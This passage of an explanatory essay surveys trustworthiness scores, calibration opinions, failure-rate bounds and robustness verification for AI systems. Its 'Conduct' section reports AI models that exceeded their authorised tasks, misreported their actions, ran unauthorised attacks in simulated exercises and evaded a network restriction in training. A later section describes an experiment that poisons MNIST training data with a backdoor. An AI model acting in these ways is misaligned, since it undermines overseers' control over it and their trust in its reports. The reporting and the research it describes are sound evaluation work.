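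They want more research on when an agent should ask questions, since too many annoy the user and too few leave the agent to guess. When doubt remains, they suggest that the agent explain which possibilities are left and what would decide between them. They accept that a number is better when another program has to act on the uncertainty, for instance by applying a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also argues that research on uncertainty should move from single questions to interactive agents.

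Whether an agent should ask a person first also depends on what it is about to do. Lin and colleagues give the example that opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but sending an email to the wrong person is not. Two runs with the same probability of failure can therefore differ in how urgently a person should step in.

### Conduct

Even a perfect estimate of success leaves out how the agent achieves it. An agent could clean up the runway records exactly as the inspector wanted but use a password it was not authorised to use. A well-calibrated confidence of 0.95 that the task will succeed would not reveal this.

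OpenAI faced a problem of this kind with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, failed to disclose accurately what it had done. The model had also become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. An evaluation that recorded only task success and how well the model predicted it could therefore have shown an improvement.

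A model can also recognise a limit and still exceed it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports on tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model carried out an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, it identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning but took it anyway. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that signs of being in a simulation may have affected the model's behaviour. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often such attacks would happen in normal use.

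Testers have to measure a system's conduct by recording what it does and comparing that with what it was allowed to do. If the system sometimes misreports its actions, they cannot rely on its own account, including its stated confidence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes another incident, in which an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. A separate monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

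## Single scores for the trustworthiness of a whole network

The authority could now ask each vendor for an ECE, a Brier score, set coverage by day and by night, an answer rate and a false-alarm rate. A single score per network would be easier to compare, and several research groups have proposed such scores. Some are based on the network's confidence, others on opinions about its training data or ratings of attributes such as fairness.

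### NetTrustScore

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from the assumptions that we trust people less the more confident they are about a wrong answer and the more hesitant they are about a right one. They cite psychology experiments in which participants rated overconfident people less favourably after learning how those people had performed. The experiments concern trust, which is an attitude, but the paper presents its scores as measures of trustworthiness.

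The basic quantity is *question-answer trust*. For one answer given with confidence C, it is

$$Q = \begin{cases} C^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The user can change the reward and the penalty through α and β, but the paper sets both to 1. A "clear" with confidence 0.95 then earns 0.95 if the runway is clear and 0.05 if it is occupied. The other measures summarise these values:

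- The *trust density* is the distribution of Q over all the images in one class.
- The *trust spectrum* lists the average Q for each class.
- *NetTrustScore* is the average of the spectrum, weighted by how often each class occurs.

The definitions leave it unclear whether to group images by the correct label or by the network's answer. An image in which the network misses a vehicle counts under "occupied" if grouped by label, but under "clear" if grouped by answer.

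Wong and colleagues computed the scores for four image classifiers on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, using the softmax value as the confidence:

| Network | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
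| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

The other columns are enough to reproduce the last one. ResNet-50 earns 0.887 on average for a right answer and 1 − 0.565 = 0.435 for a wrong one, so its score is

$$0.756 \times 0.887 + 0.244 \times 0.435 = 0.777$$

which differs from the printed 0.776 only by rounding. ResNet-50 leads MobileNet-V2 by 6.9 percentage points in accuracy but only 3.7 points in NetTrustScore, because it is more confident in its mistakes. Even so, the score ranks the four networks in exactly the same order as accuracy does.

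The finer measures are more informative. All four networks had low averages for "screen" and "monitor", which suggests that they confuse the two. For "hammer", MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 had almost the same average, but MobileNet-V2's values clustered at both extremes while many of ShuffleNet-V2's lay in the middle. In the runway example, a network that always returns "clear" with confidence 1 has a NetTrustScore of 0.99 if one image in 100 shows an occupied runway. Its trust spectrum, grouped by the correct label, is 1 for "clear" and 0 for "occupied", which shows that the network fails on every occupied runway.

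A follow-up paper, *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020), added the *trust matrix*. It has one cell for each combination of the right label and the network's answer, and each cell holds the average Q. A low value off the diagonal means that the network confidently confuses two classes, as ResNet-50 does with street signs and switches. For the authority, the important cell would be the one where the runway is occupied and the answer is "clear". Because each cell holds an average, it does not show how often the confusion happened.

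### Why NetTrustScore rewards exaggeration

With α and β at 1, question-answer trust is 1 minus the absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Since that difference is not a proper scoring rule, NetTrustScore is not proper either. Wong and colleagues do not discuss this, and published criticism of their score seems to be scarce, but the derivation takes one line. If an answer is right with probability p and the network gives it with confidence c, its expected question-answer trust is

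$$pc + (1-p)(1-c) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,c$$

When the probability p of a correct answer is above 0.5, the expected score rises with the confidence c, so it is always highest at c = 1. At p = 0.7, a calibrated confidence of 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.58, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.70.

This flaw can reverse a comparison between vendors. Suppose network B is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.999 for its 9,500 safest answers and 0.62 for the other 500. Its NetTrustScore is 0.974. Network A, which returns a confidence of 0.98 every time, scores 0.961. If its vendor changes that constant to 1, network A's score rises to 0.980, above network B's, although its confidence still doesn't help the controllers find the mistakes.

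Correcting overconfidence also lowers the score. If a network is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 0.95 confidence, those answers score 0.68 on average. Recalibrating their confidence to 0.70 lowers the average to 0.58.

Wong and colleagues suggest raising β in medicine, where confident mistakes can harm patients. But a wrong answer given with confidence 1 earns 0 whatever β is, so the change only hurts networks that admit some doubt. With β at 2, the honest answer at p = 0.7 earns 0.517 instead of 0.58, while certainty still earns 0.70. In fact, no positive values of α and β make the score proper. Honesty could be the best policy at every p only if

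$$\alpha\, p^{\alpha} = \beta\,(1-p)^{\beta}$$

held for every p between 0 and 1. The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so they can be equal at one value of p at most.

A proper replacement for NetTrustScore would be just as simple. Under a *strictly* proper scoring rule, only reporting the true belief gets the best expected score, and this remains so if the score is multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added (*Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, 2013). One minus the Brier score therefore still rewards honesty and, like NetTrustScore, rises towards 1 for better networks. At p = 0.7, its expected value is 0.79 for a network that reports 0.7 and 0.70 for one that reports certainty.

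### Subjective logic

A score of 0.5 can mean that a network failed half of a thousand tests, or that nobody has tested it and 0.5 is a guess. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book, keeps these cases apart. It replaces a single probability with an opinion, a triple of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u that sums to 1. Given r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it,

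$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where W is a constant, usually 2. Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *There Is Hope After All*, give the example of a product with ten good reports and ten bad ones. With 1,000 of each, or none at all, the opinions are quite different:

| Good and bad reports | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
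|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the projected probability, b + au, which reduces an opinion to one number. The base rate a is the probability someone would assign without any evidence, here 0.5.

Subjective logic also has rules, called fusion, for combining opinions. Cumulative fusion adds the evidence counts, which makes sense if the sources are independent. Averaging fusion averages the counts and is meant for sources that observed the same events. Using cumulative fusion on two reports about the same 1,000 images would count each image twice and make the uncertainty too small.

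The uncertainty term depends only on the amount of evidence. If the runway network gets 9,800 of 10,000 summer images right, the opinion that it answers correctly has an uncertainty of 2/10,002, or about 0.0002. The term would be just as small if the airport planned to use the network only in snow. More tests reduce the term whether or not they represent real use, so a low value does not show that the network has little epistemic uncertainty about its future inputs.

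### An opinion computed from calibration

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Calibration Error in Neural Networks through Evidence-Based Theory*, turn the bins of the ECE into an opinion about a whole network. In the revised version of September 2025, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each class, sort the test images into ten equal bins by the probability the network gives to that class.
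2. In each bin, count the images, n, and the correct classifications among them, t. Let m be the middle of the bin, such as 0.95 for the top one.
3. Count t as evidence for the network and |t − nm| as evidence against it.
4. Add up the evidence over all bins and classes, and convert the totals into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which the paper calls trust, distrust and uncertainty.

The text defines the evidence for the network as the representative probability of the bin, but the algorithm uses t. The intended definition is probably t, because the paper's formula for the total evidence also contains it. With the text's definition, each bin could contribute at most 0.95 in favour of the network but hundreds against it, and trust would usually be close to 0.

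Experiments by Ouattara and colleagues show that the opinion does reflect overconfidence. They tracked two small networks over 100 passes through the training data, with and without temperature scaling. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, trust began at about 0.65 and stayed there with temperature scaling, but drifted down without it. On CIFAR-10, trust settled at about 0.7 with temperature scaling, but fell to 0.48 without it as the network overfitted.

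For CIFAR-10, the paper reports distrust of 0.58 without temperature scaling and 0.4 with it, but in both cases trust and distrust add up to more than 1. The values are presumably rough readings from graphs with one curve per class. The text also gives an uncertainty of about 0.12, but the graph's axis is in hundredths, so the value should be about 0.0012. An uncertainty of 0.12 would correspond to only about 15 pieces of evidence.

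A larger problem is that the method cannot give a perfect network full trust. For each digit, the MNIST test set has about 1,000 images that show it and 9,000 that do not. Suppose a network always gives the right digit a probability of 1 and the others 0, and every image counts once for each digit, as the algorithm seems to require. The top bin then has 1,000 correct images, but its middle is 0.95, so the method expects 950 and counts 50 against the network. The bottom bin holds the other 9,000 images, and its middle of 0.05 adds another 450. The trust is

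$$\frac{1000}{1000 + 500 + 2} \approx 0.67$$

which is close to the 0.65 that Ouattara and colleagues report. Most of the distrust in their MNIST result probably comes from using the middle of each bin.

On the same assumptions, a network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, also scores 0.67. All 10,000 images fall in the bin with a midpoint of 0.15, so the expected number of images of a given digit is 1,500. The actual number is 1,000, and the difference of 500 counts against the network. The paper also allows the bin's average probability to be used instead of its midpoint, which would raise both networks' scores to nearly 1. The useless network would still score as well as the perfect one, because the opinion measures only calibration.

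### Opinions about the training data

Test labels can be wrong, and so can the labels a network learned from. Cheng and colleagues therefore built DeepTrust, which starts from an opinion about the training data and carries it through the network:

1. Somebody supplies an opinion about the inputs and one about the labels. The opinions about the network's weights start at complete uncertainty.
2. DeepTrust repeats the network's arithmetic with opinions. Where the network multiplies an input by a weight, it multiplies the two opinions. Where the network adds the results, it uses averaging fusion.
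3. During training, each output close enough to its label counts as evidence for the network, and each of the others counts against it. DeepTrust discounts this evidence by the opinion about the labels.
4. It fuses the opinions of the output units into one for the network. The projected probability of that opinion is what Cheng and colleagues call trustworthiness.

In the reported tests of more than 25 network layouts, none of them convolutional, trustworthiness and accuracy did not necessarily go together. Disbelief in the data lowered the score most, while complete uncertainty about the data still allowed some belief in the network.

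The DeepTrust paper also applies its method to the 2016 US presidential election. The method gave a trustworthiness of 0.21 to the prediction "Clinton wins" and 0.5 to "Trump wins", which the paper presents as a sign that it is useful. However, this is a single event, analysed after the result was known, and complete ignorance with a base rate of 0.5 also gives a score of 0.5.

*PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind the calibration method, criticises DeepTrust and proposes a replacement. One objection is that DeepTrust mixes incompatible operations, since fusion combines several sources' opinions about one claim while multiplication combines opinions about different claims. Another is that DeepTrust's computation covers only a single layer. This seems overstated, because Cheng and colleagues work through an example with a hidden layer.

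PaTAS (the Parallel Trust Assessment System) runs alongside the network and assigns an opinion to each weight. If a weight still receives corrections larger than a threshold ε during training, that counts as evidence against it. The engineer chooses ε. The output is an opinion on whether a prediction rests on reliable inputs and weights. According to the paper, this is not the probability that the prediction is correct.

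In one experiment, the researchers poisoned a third of the MNIST training images by adding a small patch and swapping the labels of sixes and nines. With a 4-by-4-pixel patch, PaTAS gave a trust of 0.90 for the clean digit 3 and 0.58 for the poisoned digit 6, but the researchers had specified which pixels and labels to distrust. In tests that estimated the input opinions from data, they also report detecting patched images without knowing the patch.

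Another experiment, on a small set of breast cancer data, shows how strongly the score depends on choices that do not affect the network's predictions:

| Opinion about the training data | ε | Test accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 0.1 | 97% | 0.88 |
| Full trust | 0.01 | 97% | 0.62 |
| Complete uncertainty | 0.1 | 85% | 0.28 |
| Half uncertainty, the rest split between trust and distrust | 0.1 | 85% | 0.11 |

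The top two rows differ only in ε, and the bottom two differ only in the assessor's opinion of the same degraded data. An authority comparing two vendors would have to fix ε and assess both training sets itself. If each vendor supplied the opinion of its own data, the more generous vendor would gain an advantage.

### Combining several attributes

None of these scores covers fairness, security or explainability. A composite score would combine separate ratings for each attribute. In their work on calibration, Ouattara and colleagues mention one such framework by Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, which covers fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability.

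Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, describe the most systematic plan, from the French research programme Confiance.ai. They accept that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict sense, because measuring means comparing a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind. They propose to assess it with methods from multi-criteria decision analysis:

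1. Arrange the relevant attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and elementary attributes at the leaves. The choice depends on the use, the operational design domain and the people affected.
2. Choose a metric or another evaluation method for each leaf.
3. Convert every result to a common scale, on which 0 means that the property is absent and 1 that the criterion is completely satisfied.
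4. Combine the converted values in a way that reflects which trade-offs the stakeholders accept.

The third step already involves judgment. An accuracy of 98% could be given a score of 0.9 if the network counts daily aircraft movements and 0 if it clears aircraft to land. The score measures how well that accuracy satisfies particular people, in line with the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness.

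The most common choice for the fourth step is a weighted sum, which lets a high value on one attribute compensate for a low value on another. Suppose one runway network gets 0.99 for accuracy, 0.20 for robustness to weather and 0.90 for explainability, and a rival gets 0.70 for all three. With equal weights, both score about 0.70, although the first may be unusable in rain. The choice of weights can also change which network ranks higher. With 60% of the weight on accuracy and 20% on each of the others, the first network scores 0.81, above the rival's 0.70. With 60% on robustness and 20% on each of the others, it scores 0.50, and the rival still scores 0.70.

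Taking the lowest value instead of the average prevents high values from compensating for low ones and gives the first network a score of 0.20. But a network with 0.20 on every attribute would get the same score, because improving any attribute other than the weakest does not raise the minimum.

Mattioli and colleagues object that a weighted sum treats the criteria as independent, and point to the Choquet integral, which assigns a weight to every combination of attributes. For three attributes with values x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃, it is

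$$x_1 + (x_2 - x_1)\,\mu_{23} + (x_3 - x_2)\,\mu_{3}$$

where μ₂₃ is the weight of the two best attributes together and μ₃ the weight of the best one alone. If the stakeholders decide that accuracy and explainability are worth only 0.3 together without robustness, and accuracy alone 0.2, the first network gets 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.43. The rival still gets 0.70.

This solves the compensation problem but requires many more decisions. Three attributes need six weights, NIST's seven characteristics would need 126, and the fifteen in the ISO/IEC vocabulary would need 32,766. A simplified version would need fewer, if the stakeholders accept it. In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described this step as work in progress, so their paper contains no overall score for a real system.

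### What a score would have to predict

Psychologists face a similar problem with properties that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, which they call constructs. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct rather than something else. For trustworthiness, the construct is whatever justifies relying on the network for a stated use. A valid score should therefore rise when reliance becomes better justified and not change for other reasons.

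Each of the worked-out scores fails part of this requirement. A vendor can raise NetTrustScore by exaggerating the network's confidence. The calibration opinion can be the same for a perfect network and a useless one. The PaTAS score changes with a threshold that has no effect on the network's answers.

A score should also predict a network's dangerous failures in service. Researchers could test this by scoring several networks before they go into service, recording their dangerous failures under the same conditions, and checking whether the scores predicted those failures better than accuracy alone. None of the experiments described above did this; they used benchmark images, a small medical data set and one past election. In its original test, NetTrustScore put the four networks in the same order as accuracy did, so it could not have ranked them any better.

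Some researchers defend a rough score on practical grounds. Wong and colleagues call their metrics "by no means perfect" and recommend using NetTrustScore to find promising candidates quickly, then examining the trust spectrum and densities more closely. They also advise developers to recompute it regularly to detect when changing data make a network less trustworthy. *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (2022) adopts the score because it is simple, easy to interpret and quick to compute.

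The argument for using a single score to monitor a network is stronger than the argument for using it to compare vendors. If an airport computes the same score for the same network every month, a sudden drop is a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows what 0.776 means in absolute terms. The airport needs correct labels for new images, because question-answer trust depends on whether each answer was right. With those labels, it could just as easily track the Brier score and the number of missed vehicles. If a vendor's update made the network more overconfident, NetTrustScore could rise, but the Brier score would get worse.

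The opposing view is that only a profile of separate attributes for a stated use is meaningful. Murthy and Sanneman argue in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust* that existing trust scores and confidence metrics for language models address a single dimension of trust. Mattioli and colleagues mention comparing two systems with radar charts, which plot each attribute on its own axis but do not show how the attributes depend on one another.

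The profile is the better choice for approving a runway network. The authority can set separate limits for missed vehicles at night, false alarms and performance in rain, and reject a network that fails any of them, however good its other results are. If two networks pass every limit and each is better on a different attribute, the profile does not determine which one to buy. The airport then has to decide which attribute matters more, and a composite score can help by making the weights explicit.

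## From test results to a claim about failure rates

An authority that sets a limit on missed vehicles needs evidence for a bound on the network's error rate in service, such as "at most one missed vehicle per 1,000 images of an occupied runway". A test only measures the error rate on the test images. Because those images are a sample, the bound has to come with a confidence level. At 99% confidence, the procedure used to calculate the bound gives too low a figure for at most 1% of possible samples.

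### How many tests without a failure

Suppose the network fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate below p with statistical confidence C, the vendor needs enough tests to push this probability down to 1 − C:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

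For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, this gives 4,603 tests without a failure. A network with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass that many tests at most 1% of the time. For small p, the number of tests needed is close to 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%.

For missed vehicles, each of these tests has to be an image of an occupied runway. If one image in 100 shows a vehicle, the 10,000 images on which the authority tested its two vendors contain only about 100 such images. A network that recognised the vehicle in all 100 would only have shown, with 99% confidence, that its miss rate is below 4.5%. Collecting 4,603 images of an occupied runway from normal operation would mean recording about 460,000 images, which takes 320 days at one image a minute. These tests would still not be independent, because a tug that stands on the runway for ten minutes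 appears in ten almost identical images. Counting each occasion once would be safer, but collecting enough of them would take far longer.

A good network can also fail the test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 37% chance of at least one miss in 4,603 images. If the authority decides in advance to allow one miss, the vendor needs about 6,600 images. A vendor who retrains the network on the image it missed needs new test images, because the network has now been trained on part of the test set.

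### One failure in a billion hours

Some requirements are far stricter. The standard example in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the limit for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. This limit is more reasonable than it looks, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

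If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ, so supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without failure, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission. They calculate that a system that just meets it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

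Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure, they derive

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, such an observer should assign a 50% chance to the next 1,000 hours also being failure-free, so the observer must see a billion failure-free hours before assigning the same chance to another billion.

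Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement seen as engineers fix each fault, and they work for modest targets. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. On that trend, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. According to Littlewood and Strigini, faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, which makes them slow to find, and removing one hardly changes the overall failure rate. In one set of large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

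Running tests faster than real time looks more promising for a neural network. Suppose an airport uses its network once an hour, when an aircraft is about to land. Butler and Finelli's formula then requires about ten billion inputs, which would take 31.7 years at their assumed 0.1 seconds per test. A computer that classifies 10,000 images a second would finish in less than two weeks. But the test would need ten billion independent, correctly labelled images, as varied as real landings. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at the debate, accepts that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the simulator and whatever decides which answers are right.

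Other kinds of evidence are of limited help. If a vendor's last ten networks all met their targets, and nothing else is known about its methods, the 1993 paper's formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will too. Running two separately developed networks and raising an alarm when either detects a vehicle also helps little, because some inputs are hard for both. If each network misses 1 vehicle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle only once in a million. If instead all the misses occur on the 1% of images that show snow, where each network independently misses a tenth of the vehicles, both miss the vehicle in 1% × 0.1 × 0.1 of the images, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

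Some engineers conclude from this that nobody should attach probabilities to software faults, and others that it was right to certify software by good practice, without a number. Littlewood and Strigini reject both conclusions. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as the 10⁻⁴ that later writers often attribute to them. In their view, what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

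The remaining option is to design the rest of the system so that no single program has to be that reliable. The UK nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 did not let anyone assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so any further reduction in risk had to come from other protection. For the runway network, a controller who looks out of the window before each landing provides similar protection.

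### Bounds from held-out images

Most networks make some errors in a test, so the authority needs a bound that allows for them. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. For n independent test images,

$$P(\text{true rate} \ge \text{observed rate} + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 with 10,000 images gives ε = 0.015. If the network got 1% of those images wrong, its true error rate is at most about 2.5%, with 99% confidence. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error rate on new data and its error rate on the data at hand, and a generalisation bound is a limit on that gap.

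Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but wasteful, because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. The binomial calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for abstention makes better use of the same data:

| Errors in 10,000 images | Hoeffding, 99% | Binomial, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.05% |

The difference is large for rare failures. A vendor using Hoeffding's inequality would need 2.3 million images without an error, instead of 4,603, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

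Both bounds assume that the vendor fixed the network before looking at the test images. If the vendor tried 100 networks on those images and submitted the best, that network may have scored well by chance. Dividing the permitted 1% chance of a wrong bound by 100 corrects for this and raises the Hoeffding bound from 2.5% to 3.1%.

### Bounds from the training data

Training is also a choice among networks, but from a vastly larger number. A network with 25 million weights of 32 bits each can take 2^800,000,000 different forms. Applying the same correction to all of them, with a million training images, gives

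$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2^{800{,}000{,}000}) + \ln(1/0.01)}{2 \times 1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 16.7$$

so the true error rate is at most 1,670 percentage points above the rate on the training images. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound is correct and worthless. Researchers call such bounds vacuous.

The classical theory replaces the number of networks with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs for which some choice of weights can produce every possible labelling. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network of the given design satisfies

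$$\text{true rate} \le \text{training rate} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2n/d)+1)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

If d is as large as n, the network could have fitted any labels, even random ones, so we can't infer its failure rate on new images from a good fit to the training images. Large image classifiers are usually in this position.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on what training did to the weights instead of everything the weights could have become. The vendor fixes a distribution P over the weights before seeing the training images and chooses another, Q, afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

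$$\text{true rate} \le \text{training rate} + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where both rates are averages over networks drawn from Q. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a useful bound if training moved it only a little from what P made likely. The bound becomes vacuous once the divergence reaches about 2n. It also applies to the average of many slightly different networks, whereas the vendor normally ships just one.

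| Bound at 99% | Added to the observed rate |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, 10,000 held-out images | 1.5 points |
| PAC-Bayes, a million training images, divergence 10,000 | 7 points |
| VC, a million training images, dimension 1,000 | 9 points |
| VC, a million training images, dimension 100,000 | 63 points |
| PAC-Bayes, a million training images, divergence 2 million | over 100 points |

In these examples, 10,000 held-out images give a tighter bound than a million training images. But the training bounds need no held-out labels, and the VC bound holds however the vendor picked the network.

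The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a project called MLEAP to find out, among other things, whether such bounds are any use in aviation. Its final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers speech recognition for air traffic control, the detection of damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. For moderately sized networks, the consortium that did the work found that the bounds could limit the generalisation gap precisely. For deep networks the computed bounds were inconclusive. The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a vendor who ranks networks by them might pick the worse one. It recommends supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation, conformal prediction and a study of the errors themselves. (The conclusions are those of the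 consortium, led by Airbus Protect, and not necessarily the agency's.)

EASA's guidance asks applicants about generalisation bounds, so the result matters in practice. For a runway network that reads camera images, the bounds are likely to be inconclusive. All of these bounds, whether computed from held-out or training data, assume that new images come from the same source as the old ones, so they don't account for changes in conditions such as snow.

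### Structural coverage and neuron coverage

Engineers who test ordinary software also ask how much of the program their tests have run, which is called structural coverage. If a program has a branch for negative altitudes and no test uses a negative altitude, the tests can't detect errors in that branch. Structural coverage is useful because programmers write separate code for separate situations.

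A neural network's program multiplies, adds and applies the same simple function over and over, whatever the image shows. Processing one photograph of an empty runway therefore runs every line, and code coverage reaches 100% after a single test. The difference between a good network and a bad one is in the weights, which code coverage doesn't measure, so a network with random weights would also reach 100% with the same photograph.

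*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed a replacement, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Its tool altered inputs both to activate more units and to make several networks for the same task disagree. It found thousands of wrong answers, including some in networks that steer cars. This shows that the tool finds faults, but not that high neuron coverage indicates a good test set.

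Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by adding a term that rewards activating more units to existing attack algorithms. Increasing neuron coverage made the test sets expose fewer defects, made their images less natural and pushed the networks' answers towards particular classes.

Neuron coverage is a doubtful measure because it does not account for combinations of units. Two images that each activate a different one of two units give full coverage, although no test has activated both units together, and a real network has far more combinations than anyone could try. More importantly for the authority, neither kind of coverage depends on whether the answers were right or how often such inputs occur, so no one can calculate a failure rate from 95% neuron coverage.

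Finding faults is a different task from estimating how often they occur. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, point out that searches that ignore the operational profile may mostly test inputs that rarely occur. Fixing the faults they find may then do little to improve reliability in service.

### Robustness around an input

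A correctly labelled test image is evidence about only one of a vast number of possible images. Testing whether the network still gives the right label when the pixels change slightly gives more evidence. *When to Trust AI*, by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, defines local robustness at an image x with right label y as the condition that the network returns y for every x′ within a distance ε of x. An x′ that breaks the condition is an adversarial example. The largest ε for which the condition holds is the maximal safe radius.

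Since there are far too many x′ to try, verification tools calculate with ranges instead. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a small network with two inputs to illustrate the problem:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$
$$z_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+3z_2),\quad z_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1+2z_2)$$
$$y_1=z_3,\quad y_2=-2z_3-z_4$$

The aim is to prove that y₁ is at least as large as y₂ whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The simplest method goes as follows:

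1. x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2.
2. z₁ + 3z₂ is then at most 8 and −z₁ + 2z₂ at most 4, so z₃ lies between 0 and 8 and z₄ between 0 and 4.
3. So y₁ is at least 0 and y₂ is at most 0, which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs.

The ranges are wider than they need to be. z₃ never actually exceeds 6, because z₁ and z₂ cannot both be 2 at once. In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, until the method can no longer prove things that are true. Such methods are sound but incomplete, meaning that a proof is reliable but a failure to find one is uninformative. Complete methods always settle the question, but need much more computation. The MLEAP consortium found that most properties anyone can verify today are local ones, and that methods of proof still have trouble with large networks. (One of its members, Numalis,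 sells a tool for such proofs.)

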